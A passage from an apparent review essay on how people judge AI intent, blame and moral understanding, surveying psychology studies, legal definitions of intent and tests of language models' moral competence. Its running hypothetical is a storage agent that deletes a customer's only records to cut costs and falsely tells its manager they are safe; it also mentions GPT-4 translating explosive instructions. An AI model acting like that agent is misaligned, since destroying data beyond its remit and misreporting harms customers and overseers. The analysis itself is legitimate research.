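In *Attributions of Morality and Mind to Artificial Intelligence after Real-World Moral Violations*, Shank and DeSanti (2018) asked people directly about intent in seven real events from the news, including a beauty contest in which an AI judge chose mostly light-skinned winners. Participants attributed moderate intentionality and awareness to the AI. Those who saw more of a mind in it also thought its behaviour more intentional. But only 43.5% of the people who read about a violation were sure that one had occurred.

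*Perceptions of Violations by Artificial and Human Actors across Moral Foundations* (Maninger and Shank, 2022) compared how people judge AI and humans who do the same things. In the second study, 281 people read one-sentence scenarios about, for example, a robot or a person jabbing a dog to make it do tricks. Participants chose one of four descriptions based on the Path Model: intentional with or without a good reason, or unintentional with or without a responsibility to act differently. They called 44% of the machines' actions intentional and 82% of the humans'. Blame averaged 2.34 out of 5 for machines and 3.88 for humans, although participants judged the acts almost equally wrong.

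Participants also thought the machines had much less ability to change what happened, so the gap in blame was not simply a matter of intent. For most kinds of violation, thinking an act more wrong increased blame less when a machine had done it than when a human had. Cruelty was an exception, as this link did not differ reliably between machines and humans. But two of the three cruelty scenarios involved insulting a woman's appearance, so they provide little evidence of how people would judge an AI that robbed a bank or destroyed records.

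In *How Do People Judge the Immorality of Artificial Intelligence Versus Humans*, Wilson, Stefanik and Shank (2022) took cases from people's own encounters with AI and wrote matching stories about humans. Participants judged the humans' behaviour as more intentional and more blameworthy than the AI's. In written comments, they often described the AI as programmed and took this to mean that it had not intended the result, which may explain the difference. They tended either to hold the humans fully responsible or to excuse their behaviour as a mistake.

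### Intentions for humans, outcomes for machines

In the largest of these projects, *How Humans Judge Machines* (2021), Hidalgo, Orghian and colleagues gave nearly 6,000 people in the United States short scenarios about car accidents, hiring decisions, disaster warnings and other topics. Some read about a human and others about a machine doing the same thing. Hidalgo and colleagues conclude that people judge humans by their intentions and machines by their outcomes. Scientific American's *Why We Forgive Humans More Readily Than Machines* describes this as a consequentialist morality for machines and a more Kantian one for people.

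The rule comes from a statistical model of how wrong an act seemed (W), given how harmful (H) and how intentional (I) the same participants thought it was. All three ratings run from 0 to 1. Leaving out a constant, the model is:

W = b₁H + b₂I + b₃HI

The last term allows intent to matter more when an act is more harmful. The estimates from the simpler version of the model were:

| Who acted | Harm (b₁) | Intention (b₂) | Harm × intention (b₃) |
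|---|---|---|---|
| Human | 0.18 | −0.16 | 0.51 |
| Machine | 0.35 | −0.17 | 0.30 |

For an extremely harmful act, going from no intention to full intention raises predicted wrongness by about 0.35 for a human and about 0.14 for a machine. For an unintended act, going from no harm to extreme harm raises it by 0.18 for a human and 0.35 for a machine. People therefore give intent less weight when judging machines, but they still give it some, and Hidalgo and colleagues acknowledge that their rule is a simplification. They also acknowledge making a "heroic assumption" by treating harm and intention as separate inputs to the model, although participants' ratings of both depended on whether a human or a machine had acted.

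As in the studies by Shank's group, people usually judged humans' actions to be more intentional than machines', but the reverse was true for a few accidents. When a falling tree or a person jumping into the road caused a crash, participants attributed more intention to a self-driving car than to a human driver. Hidalgo and colleagues explain that people tend to attribute either a lot of intention or very little to humans, while their ratings for machines cluster in between. People see a human's accident as bad luck, but a machine's as closer to an error. This fits the comments Wilson's team collected, which described a human as either fully responsible or having made a mistake.

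### Why the findings conflict

People don't seem to judge machines only by outcomes. Blame for the AI in the bank story changed depending on who chose the hacking, and blame for the fertiliser robot didn't rise when people fell ill. The findings conflict partly because they rest on different comparisons. Carro and Lagnado found that people blamed an AI more than a user who had asked only for money. Maninger and Shank found that people blamed machines less than humans who did the same thing, and Carro and Lagnado found this too when they swapped the roles.

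"Outcome" also has two meanings here. Stuart and Kneer varied luck, so that the same decision either caused illness or didn't. Hidalgo's model uses people's opinions of how harmful each act was, across scenarios that ranged from playing the wrong national anthem to killing someone. People could judge more harmful acts by a machine as worse, yet not blame the machine more when the same decision happens to turn out badly. This doesn't fully resolve the conflict, because Hidalgo and colleagues also report that people harshly judged machines that took a risk and failed, as in a story about a tsunami.

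The type of AI accounts for some of the rest. The bank story describes a powerful system that can weigh options, whereas Maninger and Shank's machines include a weight-loss kiosk and a smart home device. The experiment with the three fertiliser robots shows that people can be far more willing to attribute knowledge to a more capable machine that makes the same decision. The kind of act may matter as well. In one experiment that Stuart and Kneer mention, people attributed an intention to deceive to a robot as readily as to a human, but in another they refused to attribute artistic intentions to AI systems. Capability cannot explain the difference in blame in the bank story, however, where the same AI received 47 or 74 points depending on what Brown had asked for.

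Wording alone can affect these judgments. Dawtry and Callan (2023), in *Hazardous machinery*, described accidents such as a factory worker being impaled by a metal rod, and called the equipment either an "autonomous robot" or a "machine". The stories were otherwise identical. In two experiments with about 145 people each, calling the equipment a robot raised ratings of its agency by about 0.3 points on a seven-point scale, and blame by about as much. It did not affect how much people thought the equipment could feel. The differences are reliable but small, so a label alone could not produce a gap like the one between 44% and 82%.

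Describing a machine's thoughts seems to matter more than what the machine is called. *The impact of action descriptions on attribution of moral responsibility towards robots* (2025) reports seven experiments with stories like Knobe's, in which a human or a robot brings about a good or bad side effect. When the stories included mental descriptions, people judged the human's bad side effects more intentional than the good ones, as they did with Knobe's chairman. They also held the robot more responsible for bad side effects than for good ones, but did not judge the bad ones more intentional. The worry that moral disapproval inflates judgments of intent may therefore apply less to robots than to people.

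The pattern changed when the researchers removed the descriptions of mental states and clarified the question about responsibility. Participants then judged good side effects more intentional than bad ones, for both humans and robots. The researchers suggest that people choose a charitable explanation unless the story mentions a guilty state of mind. Because the two changes were made together, it isn't certain which one mattered, but rewording a question about responsibility seems unlikely to reverse answers about intent.

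Differences in the rating scales make the numbers hard to compare. Maninger and Shank made people choose between "intentional" and "unintentional", so their 44% could mean that people disagree with each other about machines or that individuals are unsure. An average near the middle of a longer scale, such as the moderate intentionality that Shank and DeSanti report, is ambiguous in the same way. Hidalgo found that ratings for machines cluster away from the extremes, which suggests that uncertainty is at least part of the explanation. In the bank story, each participant rated both the AI and Brown, which may have encouraged them to contrast the two. Wilson and colleagues tested one kind of contrast by showing participants the human version of a story while they judged the AI version, or the reverse, and found no significant effect.

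The explanation that fits the most results is that some stories state what the AI knew or decided, while others leave readers to infer it. The fertiliser story says that the robot knows about the pollution, and the bank story says that the AI "took the initiative" and "decided, autonomously" to hack the accounts. Participants accepted both descriptions and assigned blame accordingly. Maninger and Shank's scenarios mostly describe only behaviour, and participants inferred intent far more often for a human than for a machine. None of these studies settles the matter, because none tells the same story about a human and an AI, with and without a statement of what each was trying to do. If this explanation is right, opinions about a real incident will depend heavily on whether the report says that the AI "decided" to cause the harm or only that the harm occurred.

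### What participants were asked

The questions also differed across studies, and several that mentioned intent did not cover whether the harm was the AI's goal or its chosen means. For instance, the storage agent could have deleted the folder intentionally without meaning to lose the records. In the table, "no" means the researchers report no separate rating.

| Study | Intent | Foresight | Moral understanding | Feeling |
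|---|---|---|---|---|
| Carro and Lagnado | Only in participants' own explanations | Foreseeability of the outcome | No | No |
| Stuart and Kneer | Whether the agent wanted to pollute | Whether it knew it would pollute | No | No |
| Kneer and Stuart | No | Whether the robot knew of the risk | No | Varied in the story, but not rated |
| Shank and DeSanti | Intentionality | Awareness | No | No |
| Maninger and Shank | Whether the action was intentional | No | No | No |
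| Wilson and colleagues | Intentionality | No | No | No |
| Hidalgo and colleagues | How intentional the action was | No | No | No |
| *The impact of action descriptions on attribution of moral responsibility towards robots* | Intentionality | No | No | No |
| Dawtry and Callan | Only general agency, such as self-control | No | No | Whether the equipment could feel |

The column for moral understanding is empty. The more capable fertiliser robots come closest because they had concepts of pollution and human health, which would let them predict that people might fall ill. But the story gives no information about whether they could understand that making people ill is wrong.

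## Do people think AI understands right and wrong, and does that change blame?

Researchers have asked people about the moral capacities of AI, but mostly about AI systems in general and seldom about a particular harm. *Robots, Chatbots, Self-Driving Cars* (Ladak, Wilks and colleagues, 2025) is the broadest survey. In it, 975 people in the United States saw pictures and short descriptions of 14 AI systems and 12 other things, ranging from a plate to an adult human. Each participant rated 13 of the 26 on scales from 0 to 100. The agency score averaged one question about making plans and working towards goals and another about self-control. The "moral agency" score averaged one question about how morally wrong it would be for the entity to harm a person and another about how much it would deserve to be held morally responsible for a bad outcome.

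People credited AI with only modest agency. Cicero, a program Meta built to play the negotiation game Diplomacy, scored highest of the AI systems at 39, which was statistically indistinguishable from a toddler's score and far below an adult's 94. But on moral agency, Cicero scored higher than only two other AI systems, a chess program and a robot vacuum cleaner. Tesla's self-driving car had the highest moral agency score of the AI systems at 55, about the same as a chimpanzee's. On average, an AI system rated ten points higher on agency was rated less than three points higher on moral agency.

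These figures don't show that people think a Tesla understands right and wrong. Someone can believe that it would be terrible for a car to hit a pedestrian, and want something to be held responsible, without believing that the car understands why it would be terrible. Ladak and colleagues suggest that the car scored highly because it could do serious physical harm, which doesn't depend on what it understands. Their measure of moral agency is closer to blame than to moral understanding.

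### A scale that asks about morality

The perceived moral agency scale is a questionnaire that the communication researcher Jaime Banks published in 2019. One set of statements is about how well a machine seems able to tell right from wrong and make moral judgments. Another is about how much the machine depends on its programming and on the people who control it. Someone who thinks a robot does only what its programming dictates gives it a low score for agency.

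In *Large language model attributes and perceived moral agency of artificial moral advisors*, Liew, Tan and colleagues (2026) adapted this scale for chatbots. They kept six statements about morality and used four about agency, which they reworded to describe independence instead of dependence. Their 758 respondents, mostly students in Malaysia, imagined asking a chatbot such as ChatGPT about personal dilemmas, for example about abortion or a clash between religious belief and personal choice.

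Ratings of agency and morality correlated at about 0.5 after correction for measurement error, so respondents saw the two as related but distinct. Those who found chatbots intelligent or likeable also rated them as more moral, but not as more independent. People can apparently think a chatbot is good at moral questions while still regarding it as a program with no will of its own.

However, "agency" here means independence from programming, and a system can plan well without it. A satnav plans routes, for example, but nobody thinks it is independent of its programming. The survey therefore doesn't show whether people separate planning from moral understanding. Each participant also gave all their ratings in one sitting, so the survey can't show which impressions cause the others.

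### From intelligence to morality

*Is an Intelligent Machine a Moral Machine?* (Myers and Everett, 2026) tested whether people who see that an AI agent is good at reaching its goals assume that it also knows right from wrong. In nine experiments, nearly 4,000 people in Britain read about an AI called OmegaAI or, in some versions of the later experiments, a man called Tom.

Three of the experiments defined intelligence narrowly, as the ability to achieve whatever goal one is working towards. This is close to planning and doesn't include knowing which goals are good. Participants then rated OmegaAI's moral competence and moral motivation separately. For competence, they rated how well it knows moral norms and understands "when and why we say certain things are morally wrong", how well it can predict morally good and bad outcomes, and how well it can explain why its action was right or wrong.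 For motivation, they judged whether it cares about avoiding harm, helping others and being fair.

In one experiment, participants rated an agent of very low intelligence, then rated it again after a breakthrough made it superhumanly intelligent. Ratings of moral competence rose by about 2.5 points on a seven-point scale for both Tom and OmegaAI. Ratings of moral motivation rose by about 0.8 points for Tom and 1.75 for OmegaAI. In another experiment, participants said they expected the boost in intelligence to make the agent more competent and better motivated.

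Myers and Everett think the inference about competence is fairly reasonable, since a more capable system may well be better at learning and applying moral norms. They object to the inference about motivation. Some writers on AI safety hold that an agent of any intelligence could have almost any goal (the orthogonality thesis). If they are right, an improvement in OmegaAI's ability to reach its goals is no evidence about whether it wants to help anyone.

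This is the best evidence so far that people infer moral understanding from an ability to achieve goals. But the change in the story was extreme. An agent with very low intelligence presumably understands little about anything, including morality, so ratings could rise a lot. The competence score also combines understanding with predicting outcomes, which is partly foresight, and answers to its three questions were closely correlated. Participants may not have distinguished an AI that knows what will happen from one that knows why it would be wrong.

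The American survey asked about responsibility, not understanding, and described Cicero as a program for playing a board game. This may explain why the low moral rating for Cicero, the best planner in that survey, seems to clash with this result. OmegaAI has no stated purpose, so readers can imagine a mind that is good at everything. A storage agent falls between the two, because it has a narrow job but plainly handles language, files and customers.

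### Rating the answer and rating the machine

People often rate moral answers written by AI very highly. In *Attributions toward artificial agents in a modified Moral Turing Test*, Aharoni, Fernandes and colleagues (2024) collected pairs of explanations of why ten acts, such as robbing a man at gunpoint or wearing a T-shirt to a funeral, were or were not wrong. A university student wrote one explanation in each pair, and GPT-4, an OpenAI model released in 2023, wrote the other. The 286 Americans in the final sample were not told about the AI when they compared the explanations, and only seven guessed that an AI had written any of them.

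Participants preferred GPT-4's explanations to the student's on seven of ten qualities. They thought the author was more intelligent, rational, trustworthy, fair and virtuous, and a better person, and they agreed with the explanations more. The preference was consistent but modest. Across the ten pairs, the typical participant chose GPT-4 one more time than the student for virtue and three more times for intelligence.

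Dillion and colleagues (2025) set a harder test. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI's GPT-4o outperforms human experts in moral reasoning, study finds*, 900 people compared a later OpenAI model's advice on 50 dilemmas with that of the philosopher Kwame Anthony Appiah, who writes an ethics column for The New York Times. Participants rated the model's advice as more morally correct, trustworthy, thoughtful and accurate, though not significantly more nuanced. Scientific American quotes the researchers' conclusion that such models have "in some respects achieved human-level expertise in moral reasoning".

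People can rate an AI's moral answers highly without believing that it understands right and wrong. In Aharoni's experiment, people who called the author virtuous thought they were judging a person. They might have changed their minds about the author on learning that it was GPT-4. *Stylistic Language Drives Perceived Moral Superiority of LLMs*, a reply to the study, attributes the high ratings to style. GPT-4's explanations were also somewhat longer than the students', averaging 405 characters against 324.

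Participants preferred the AI's answers in the comparison. Aharoni and colleagues then revealed that an AI had written half the explanations, and later asked for general opinions about AI. On a scale from 1 to 5, participants averaged 2.6 on how likely a computer was ever to surpass a human in moral intelligence, 2.4 on how willing they would be to ask an AI for moral advice, and 3.5 on how far AI systems should be held responsible for the information they share. These were broad questions, and some people may have had the company behind the AI in mind when they answered the last one. Even so, the averages suggest that holding an AI responsible doesn't require a high opinion of its moral intelligence.

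People are even warier of letting machines make moral decisions. *People Are Averse to Machines Making Moral Decisions* (Bigman and Gray, 2018) reports nine studies covering driving, law, medicine and the military. Participants objected to machines making moral decisions even when the decisions turned out well, and the objection was linked to a belief that machines can neither fully think nor fully feel. The researchers tried to reduce the aversion in several ways, including limiting the machine to giving advice, but found it hard to eliminate. More recently, researchers quoted in Knowledge at Wharton, a business school magazine, find that most people are comfortable with AI making data-driven decisions but sceptical about moral ones that need context and nuance.

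That aversion doesn't directly measure how well people think AI understands morality either. Someone might think an AI understands morality perfectly well and still want a person to decide, because a person can be voted out or sued. But the aversion does show why we can't infer from people's admiration for an AI's moral advice that they believe it is a competent moral agent.

### Whether a more human-like mind brings more blame

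If understanding is a precondition for blame, as the Path Model holds, people who credit an AI with moral understanding should blame it more. The experiments closest to testing this vary how human-like the AI's mind seems. In the first study in *It's the AI's fault, not mine* (Joo, 2024), 180 people read about incidents based on real ones, such as a photo service that labelled pictures of Black people as gorillas. They divided responsibility among the AI, its programmer, the company and the government, giving the AI about 8% on average. The AI's share rose by nearly four percentage points for each extra point of perceived mind on a seven-point scale.

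Joo then changed the description of the AI. In one experiment, an AI put high-status staff first in line for COVID-19 vaccines or censored important news. Some participants read about a nameless program and others about an AI presented as a person, such as Tay, a tall 30-year-old who likes hiking and has a dog. Ratings of the AI's fault averaged 2.4 out of 7 for the nameless program and 3.0 for the human-like one.

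In a further experiment, 101 people judged a case in which an AI showed violent videos to a three-year-old. Calling the AI Tony, giving it a guitar and saying that it could make intentional decisions raised its share of responsibility from 6% to 10%, while the company's share fell from 29% to 23%. Both differences were only just significant in a one-sided test, which checks only for a change in the predicted direction, and neither would have been significant in the usual two-sided test. The company's share may also have fallen partly because the shares had to add up to 100%, so they couldn't all rise. When participants rated each party on its own scale, as in the vaccine and news stories, blame for the humans did not fall.

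Joo measured perceived mind by asking whether the AI was aware of its surroundings, could plan, could make intentional decisions, could feel emotions and had a personality. None of these questions concerns right and wrong. A reader who pictures Tony as a fun-loving guitarist may assume that he has aims and feelings and knows it is wrong to show a toddler a violent cartoon. Any of these assumptions could have led readers to blame him more. The story also states that Tony can make intentional decisions, so it changes what readers think about his intent along with their other assumptions about him.

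Sullivan and Wamba (2022), in *Moral Judgments in the Age of Artificial Intelligence* (Journal of Business Ethics), examined why people blame an AI that seems to have caused harm intentionally. They used mediation analysis, which checks whether a third factor could account for the link between two others. In two of their three experiments, perceived experience accounted for part of the link between perceived intent and blame, but perceived agency did not. People who thought the harm was intentional tended to credit the AI with more feeling, and those who did tended to blame it more.

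The result is surprising because theories that pair an agent with a patient tie blame to agency, but it is not isolated. When Joo analyzed both kinds of perceived mind together, each additional point of perceived experience predicted about four more percentage points of responsibility for the AI, while each point of perceived agency predicted only one. In the survey of 26 entities, Ladak and colleagues found that experience predicted moral agency about as strongly as planning and self-control did among AI systems, but added almost nothing among the other entities.

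One explanation is that people treat feeling as a sign of moral understanding. Joo argues that an agent needs social and emotional abilities to grasp how its actions affect others, which resembles Shoemaker's claim that accountability requires something like empathy. Another explanation is that blame seems pointless unless its target can feel bad about what it did. If so, people wouldn't blame a machine that understood morality perfectly but felt nothing. The mediation studies can't show which explanation is right, because they measured perceived agency (reasoning and pursuing goals) and experience (feeling and consciousness), but not whether people thought the AI could tell right from wrong. Mediation analysis also can't show that seeing more feeling in the AI caused people to blame it, since they may have credited it with feelings because they already blamed it.

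Other findings suggest that people can blame an AI without believing it has feelings, although that belief may increase blame. Giving Kneer and Stuart's fertiliser robot something like emotions made no detectable difference to blame. *Folk Understanding of Artificial Moral Agency* (Noh, 2025), a meta-analysis of psychological experiments, concludes that people treat some real AI systems as moral agents even when they don't attribute consciousness or free will to them.

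### An experiment that would separate intent from understanding

None of these studies varies an AI's intent and its moral understanding independently, and apparently no published experiment does. An experiment based on the storage case could. In every version, an equally capable agent searches for a backup, finds none, logs that the customer will lose its records, and deletes them. This keeps foresight, outcome and general intelligence the same. Intelligence has to be held constant because Myers and Everett's participants inferred moral understanding from it.

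The story would vary intent by having the agent delete the folder either to drive away an expensive customer or only to free disk space. In the second version, the agent would also have deleted the folder if the customer had kept a copy.

To vary moral understanding, the story would report what an outside team found when it tested the agent after the incident. In one version, the agent can work out which acts are wrong in new situations, explain why, and treat those reasons as counting against an act. In the other, it can recite the firm's rules and predict who will object, but it can't see why anything is wrong or apply the rules' purpose to a new case. The agent knows the rules in both versions, so they don't differ in whether it knew that deletion was forbidden. The tests come after the incident so that the developer doesn't look negligent for releasing an agent it knew was defective.

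Combining the two changes gives four versions, and each participant would read one. The table shows how much blame each hypothesis predicts the agent will receive in each version.

| Hypothesis | Intends the loss, understands | Intends the loss, does not understand | Only foresees the loss, understands | Only foresees the loss, does not understand |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Blame requires moral understanding | High | Low | Medium | Low |
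| Intent matters and understanding does not | High | High | Medium | Medium |
| Intent and understanding each add to blame | High | Medium | Medium | Low |
| People assume that any agent able to plan also understands | High | High | Medium | Medium |

Participants need to rate the agent's understanding as well as its fault, because two of the hypotheses predict the same blame. If people think understanding is irrelevant to blame, they will accept that the agent lacks it and blame the agent anyway. If they assume that an agent that can plan also understands right and wrong, they will disregard the outside team's findings and rate the agent as understanding in all four versions.

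Participants should also say what the agent was trying to achieve, whether it expected the loss and whether it can feel anything. Because of the Knobe effect, the question about intent should avoid the word "intentionally". The ratings of feeling would help test whether seeing the agent as able to feel explains any effect of moral understanding on blame, though a stronger test would also vary whether the agent in the story can feel. Half the participants could rate blame before the agent's mental states and half after, to check whether people adjust one rating to fit the other.

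Participants should be asked about wrongness separately from blame, because someone who excuses the agent can be expected to blame it less but still call the deletion wrong. They should also rate how much they blame the agent, the developer, the firm and the manager on separate scales that don't have to add up to 100%, so that lower blame for the agent doesn't automatically mean higher blame for a human.

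The experiment would have to be larger than most described so far. Suppose that understanding raises blame by 0.3 standard deviations when the agent intends the loss and not at all when it doesn't. To have an 80% chance of detecting that difference, researchers would need about 350 people for each version, or 1,400 in all. If understanding raised blame by the same amount in both cases, 350 people in total would be enough.

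Using an AI agent instead of a human character in this design would show how missing moral understanding affects blame, separate from the effects of illness or upbringing. A story about a person who can't understand why destroying someone's records is wrong has to explain the defect by an illness, a brain injury or a terrible childhood, and each of those brings sympathy and doubts about the person's true self. A story about an AI can simply state that it lacks the ability. The results would not transfer directly to people.

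## Do current AI systems have intentions or moral understanding?

A story can state what an AI wants and understands, but investigators have to infer both for a real system. The evidence is stronger for intent than for moral understanding. AI models can choose means to a goal and change what they do once the goal is secure, so they have intentions in the sense of pursuing goals by chosen means, at least within a single task. They also know a great deal about which acts people consider wrong and why, but researchers disagree about how much that knowledge governs what the models do.

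### Legal intent, rewritten for algorithms

Ashton (2021), in *Definitions of intent suitable for algorithms*, adapts the criminal law's definitions of intent so that they can apply to a program. An agent directly intends a result if:

1. it could have acted differently;
2. it is able to observe or infer the result;
3. by its own estimate, its action could cause the result; and
4. it aims at the result, or another available action would, by its own estimate, have been less likely to cause it.

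The third condition requires foresight, but the result need not be likely. An assassin who fires from so far away that he expects to miss still intends to kill his target.

A further definition covers means: an agent that intends an end also intends any step necessary to reach it. Ashton cites a 1960 English case in which a man bribed a mayor in an attempt to expose corruption. The court held that he had still intended to corrupt a public official. By this definition, the storage agent intended to delete the folder, because deletion was how it would cut costs.

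Oblique intent covers side effects. Suppose someone plants a bomb on an aircraft to claim the insurance. He doesn't need the passengers to die, but he is practically certain that they will if the bomb goes off. Ashton counts the deaths as obliquely intended even if the bomb is unreliable, because they are almost certain if the plan succeeds. A storage agent that was practically certain that no backup existed would therefore obliquely intend the loss of the records, while one that thought a backup probably existed might only be reckless. Oblique intent is a strong form of foresight, since the agent neither wants nor needs the result. Ashton thinks oblique intent is especially important for algorithms, because a program with a single objective is more likely to cause harm as a side effect than to aim at it.

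The second half of condition 4 blurs the line between direct and oblique intent. The storage agent could have left the folder alone, which was less likely to destroy the records, so a literal reading of the condition makes the loss directly intended. It would also make the passengers' deaths directly intended, though Ashton classes them as oblique. Ashton defends the clause on the grounds that courts already reason this way. They can't observe a defendant's thoughts, so they infer that someone who fires a loaded gun at another person's head meant to harm him. That inference is reasonable for a gunshot, but the same rule would count almost any foreseen and avoidable harm as an aim.

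None of these definitions requires moral understanding. Ashton notes that one account of moral responsibility requires an agent to know the moral significance of its act. Ashton calls this requirement "problematic in an AI" and leaves it out on the principle that ignorance of the law is no excuse. A program could therefore meet every condition for intending a harm without understanding why the harm is wrong.

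### If the outcome were going to happen anyway

*The Reasons that Agents Act* (Ward, MacDermott and colleagues, 2024) defines intent by an agent's reasons for acting. Roughly, an agent intends an outcome if guaranteeing the same outcome from some other action would make that action just as good for the agent. In one of the paper's examples, Bob burns down his garage for the insurance money, knowing that the fire will destroy Alice's car. He intends to get the money, because he would no longer want the fire if he were going to get the money anyway. The car's destruction is a side effect, since he would still want the fire even if the car were going to be destroyed without it.

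The formal version compares expected utilities, meaning how well the agent expects to do by its own standards. Let π be the course of action it chose, π′ an alternative, and Y a set of outcomes. The agent intends Y if

EU(π) ≤ EU(π′, with Y fixed as it would be under π)

and no smaller set of outcomes satisfies the inequality.

Invented payoffs can illustrate this in the storage case. Suppose the agent gains 100 points if the storage bill falls and loses 20 if a customer's records disappear. Deleting the folder does both, so it is worth 80 points, while keeping it is worth 0. A second agent aims to drive away an expensive customer, who will leave if the records disappear. It gains 100 points if the customer leaves and nothing from a lower bill, so deleting the folder is worth 100 and keeping it is worth 0. The table shows what keeping the folder would be worth if certain outcomes were going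 to happen anyway.

| What happens even if the agent keeps the folder | Cost-cutting agent (deleting is worth 80) | Agent driving the customer away (deleting is worth 100) |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 0 | 0 |
| The bill falls | 100 | 0 |
| The records disappear | −20 | 100 |
| Both | 80 | 100 |

The cost-cutting agent intends the saving, because it would do better to keep the folder if the bill were going to fall anyway. The loss of the records is a side effect, because the agent would still do better to delete the folder if the records were going to disappear anyway. Guaranteeing both outcomes makes keeping and deleting equally good, but guaranteeing the saving alone already removes the reason to delete, so the rule about smaller sets excludes the loss. The second agent intends the loss as a means of getting rid of the customer, and the lower bill is a side effect.

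The cost-cutting agent foresees the loss and counts it as a cost, but does not intend it. This fits the distinction between intent and foresight, but a harmful system could be judged too leniently if nobody also asked what it foresaw. Ashton's companion paper, *Extending counterfactual accounts of intent to include oblique intent* (2021), warns that unacceptable outcomes can be classed as unintended side effects under a narrow definition of intent, and proposes adding oblique intent to definitions of this kind.

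The definition doesn't solve the problem of closeness. Whoever applies it must first decide whether erasing the folder and losing the only copy of the records are two events or one, which is the question that made the case difficult. If they are two, the loss is a side effect, as in the table. If they are one, the agent intends the loss, because if something else were certain to erase the records, the bill would fall anyway and the agent would gain nothing by deleting them itself.

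### Trying the test on real systems

An observer can't usually read an agent's payoffs, so Ward and colleagues also give a behavioural version of the test. The observer makes an outcome certain, then checks whether the agent acts differently. This gives the same answer as the payoff version if the agent was fully rational and understood its situation correctly.

They first apply the test to programs that other researchers had trained to play CoinRun, a video game in which the player must reach a coin. One program had trained only on levels with the coin at the far right. It ran to the right-hand end even when researchers put the coin directly in front of it, so by this test it did not intend to get the coin. Another program had trained on levels with the coin in many different places, and it went for the coin wherever it was. On levels with the coin at the far right, both programs would have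 appeared to want the coin.

Ward and colleagues then tested GPT-4. When a user with a suspected heart attack asked about chewing aspirin, the model told him to call for emergency help and not to treat himself. When the user added that an ambulance was on its way, it recommended the aspirin. They take this as evidence that GPT-4 intended the user to get medical help. They also instructed the model to make a user say "banana". It steered the conversation towards the word, stopped once the user said it, and kept going if the user said "apple" instead. When they told it that the user would say "banana" only after saying "monkey", it first tried to get the user to say "monkey", which is a simple case of intending a means.

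In one flawed trial, GPT-4 translated French instructions for making the explosive C-4, but refused when the user added that he already knew how to make it. Taken literally, the test implied that the model had intended to teach him. Ward and colleagues suggest that the model may not have recognised what the instructions were for until the added sentence named the explosive, or that the sentence may have changed how the model balanced being helpful against avoiding harm. Under either explanation, the added sentence did more than guarantee an outcome, so the refusal could have had another cause.

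Investigators could use the same method on the storage agent by running it again in a copy of its original environment. In one set of runs, a discount from the supplier would already have produced the same saving. In another, the records in the folder would already be unreadable. If the agent leaves the folder alone in the first set but deletes it in the second, it was probably trying to save money when it deleted the original. To test the false report, investigators could give the agent an up-to-date file list. If it then stops telling the manager that the records are safe, the report was probably a mistake. If it continues, they have reason to suspect deception and can check whether it also lies when nobody could reverse the deletion.

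### Is this really intention?

A system can pass the behavioural test without having a mind in any ordinary sense. A thermostat leaves the heating off if something else warms the room, so by the test it intends the room to be warm. Ward and colleagues acknowledge that their definition covers a very broad range of systems, and say that it fits a system better the more closely it resembles a rational agent. In *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models*, Freire, Nahon and colleagues (2026) discuss the related idea of the "intentional stance", the philosopher Daniel Dennett's term for predicting a system's behaviour by treating it as if it had beliefs and goals. They warn that such descriptions can be useful without establishing that the system has human-like intentions.

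How serious this objection is depends on what "intention" is meant to explain. A description in terms of goals is more useful for an AI agent than for a thermostat, because the agent can find steps that nobody programmed and replace one that fails. Knowing its goal lets an investigator predict what it will do in situations that no one has tried. That is enough for intent as a goal or a chosen means, but no behavioural test could satisfy those who hold that intending is a kind of experience.

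Another objection is that language models have no stable goals for a test to find. Libert, Prinzhorn and Henselmans (2026), in *Moral Competence Before Moral Content*, put nine frontier models in charge of three simulated jobs. In one, an agent monitoring an industrial site detects a chemical leak. It has instructions to wait for legal review, but the evidence suggests that only immediate action will prevent a spill. Libert and colleagues wrote five versions of each scenario that differed only in wording, combined them with five levels of stakes, and ran every combination 100 times. Rewording alone could change the rate at which a model took a given action by up to 99 percentage points. No model behaved coherently in all three jobs, and doing well in one did not predict doing well in another.

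The choices were designed to be hard, with two defensible options each, so the results probably overstate how erratic the models would be in easier cases. The results are also better evidence against lasting goals than against intentions, since a person who changes his mind every day may still fully intend what he does today. But instability does make the behavioural test harder to carry out, because one rerun with an altered prompt proves little if a trivial rewording can change what the agent does. Investigators would need to test many wordings of both the original and the altered situation, and compare how often the agent takes the action in each.

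### Performing well and being competent

In a 2026 paper in *Nature*, Haas and colleagues at Google DeepMind and several universities distinguish moral performance from moral competence. A model performs well if its answers are morally appropriate, and it is competent if it gives those answers because of the considerations that make them appropriate. "You can perform well but not understand," the philosopher Joshua May, a co-author, told his university's news site, UAB Reporter (2026).

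A model may only be imitating moral reasoning, a concern that Libert and colleagues call the "facsimile problem". Language models are trained on enormous amounts of text, including the standard moral puzzles and centuries of commentary on them, so a model can condemn lying in familiar words without having worked out what is wrong with a particular lie. Hills's account of moral understanding raises the same concern about a student who has merely learned that plagiarism is a kind of stealing. The remedy in both cases is to test the model or the student on new examples.

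Haas and colleagues propose questions that a model is unlikely to have seen and that steer it towards a wrong answer. *Google proposes a new method to test whether AI understands ethics* describes an example in which a father donates sperm to help his son have a child. The arrangement superficially resembles incest but raises different ethical issues. A model that relies on the resemblance may condemn the arrangement for the wrong reason.

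They also want researchers to repeat each question with small changes, some morally relevant and some not. Deceiving a spouse is usually wrong but may be fine when planning a surprise party, whereas the day of the week makes no difference. In the storage case, a competent agent should treat the deletion differently if the customer had asked for it, but not if the folder had a different name. Existing models often fail such checks. In one study Haas and colleagues cite, models gave substantially different and sometimes opposite answers to the same question when the format changed from multiple choice to a short open answer.

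May does not think current AI systems are morally competent, though he thinks future ones might be. In *Beyond Verdicts*, Snoswell, Kilov and Lazar doubt that existing tests assess moral reasoning adequately. Cosmos Institute's *Are Frontier Models Good at Ethics?*, however, describes current systems as "probably more adept at moral reasoning than the median human".

### What models notice

The most optimistic results concern how well models recognise what matters in a moral problem. *MoReBench* (Chiu, Lee and colleagues, 2025) contains 1,000 dilemmas. For each one, experts wrote a rubric, a list of points that a good analysis should cover, such as who stands to lose from a decision. The models' written answers scored surprisingly low against these rubrics.

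Zhu and Lazar (2026), in *Are LLMs Bad at Moral Reasoning?*, argue that the comparison was unfair because the humans had written rubrics and the models had written essays, which can be good without mentioning every consideration. They therefore asked models to write rubrics for 100 of the cases and used another model to check how much of the human rubrics the new ones covered.

| Model | Human rubric covered by the model's open-ended answer | Human rubric covered by the model's rubric |
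|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 70.9% | 89.0% |
| GPT-5.4 | 68.2% | 88.0% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 71.9% | 83.6% |
| LLaMA 3.1 8B | 53.5% | 86.2% |
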